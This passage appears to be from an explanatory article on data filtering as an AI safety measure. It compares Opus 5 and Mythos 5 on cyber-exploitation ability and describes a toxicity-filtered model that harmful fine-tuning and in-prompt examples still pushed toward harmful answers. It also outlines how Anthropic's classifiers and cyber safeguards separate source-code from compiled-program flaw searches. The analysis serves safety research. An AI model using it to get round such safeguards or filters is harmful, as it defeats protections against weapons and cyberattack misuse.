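Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The gap might come from withholding cybersecurity training or from other differences between the two models. Only testing a version of Opus 5 with that training could show which explanation is right. The gap was smaller when the UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Opus 5. That version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5, though the network had no active defenders.

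### Withholding facts and withholding skills

Leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training is a milder step than filtering, because the model is still trained on ordinary code, which teaches much of the same skill. A filter that prevented the model from learning that skill would have to remove the ordinary code too, which would make the model a poor programming assistant.

The distinction between facts and skills fits a hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance*. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. This may explain why filtering worked for biology when other groups had got mixed results from filtering toxic text. The researchers tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters whose training data had been filtered for toxic text. It resisted harmful further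 training only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and examples in the prompt drew harmful answers from it more easily. Finding software flaws is a skill rather than a tendency, but a model can likewise learn it from millions of documents that no filter would flag.

Biology also involves skills, such as designing an experiment or seeing why one failed. WMDP consists of factual questions, so the filtering results don't extend to these skills. Filtering also hasn't let developers drop other protections. As a precaution, Anthropic still treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it runs classifiers on conversations to block such use.

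In cybersecurity, too, Anthropic separates benign from dangerous use outside the model. The safeguards on Opus 5 let any user search source code for flaws, since people who have the source code are usually trying to fix it. The safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often a step in an attack, though some people do it for harmless reasons. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.
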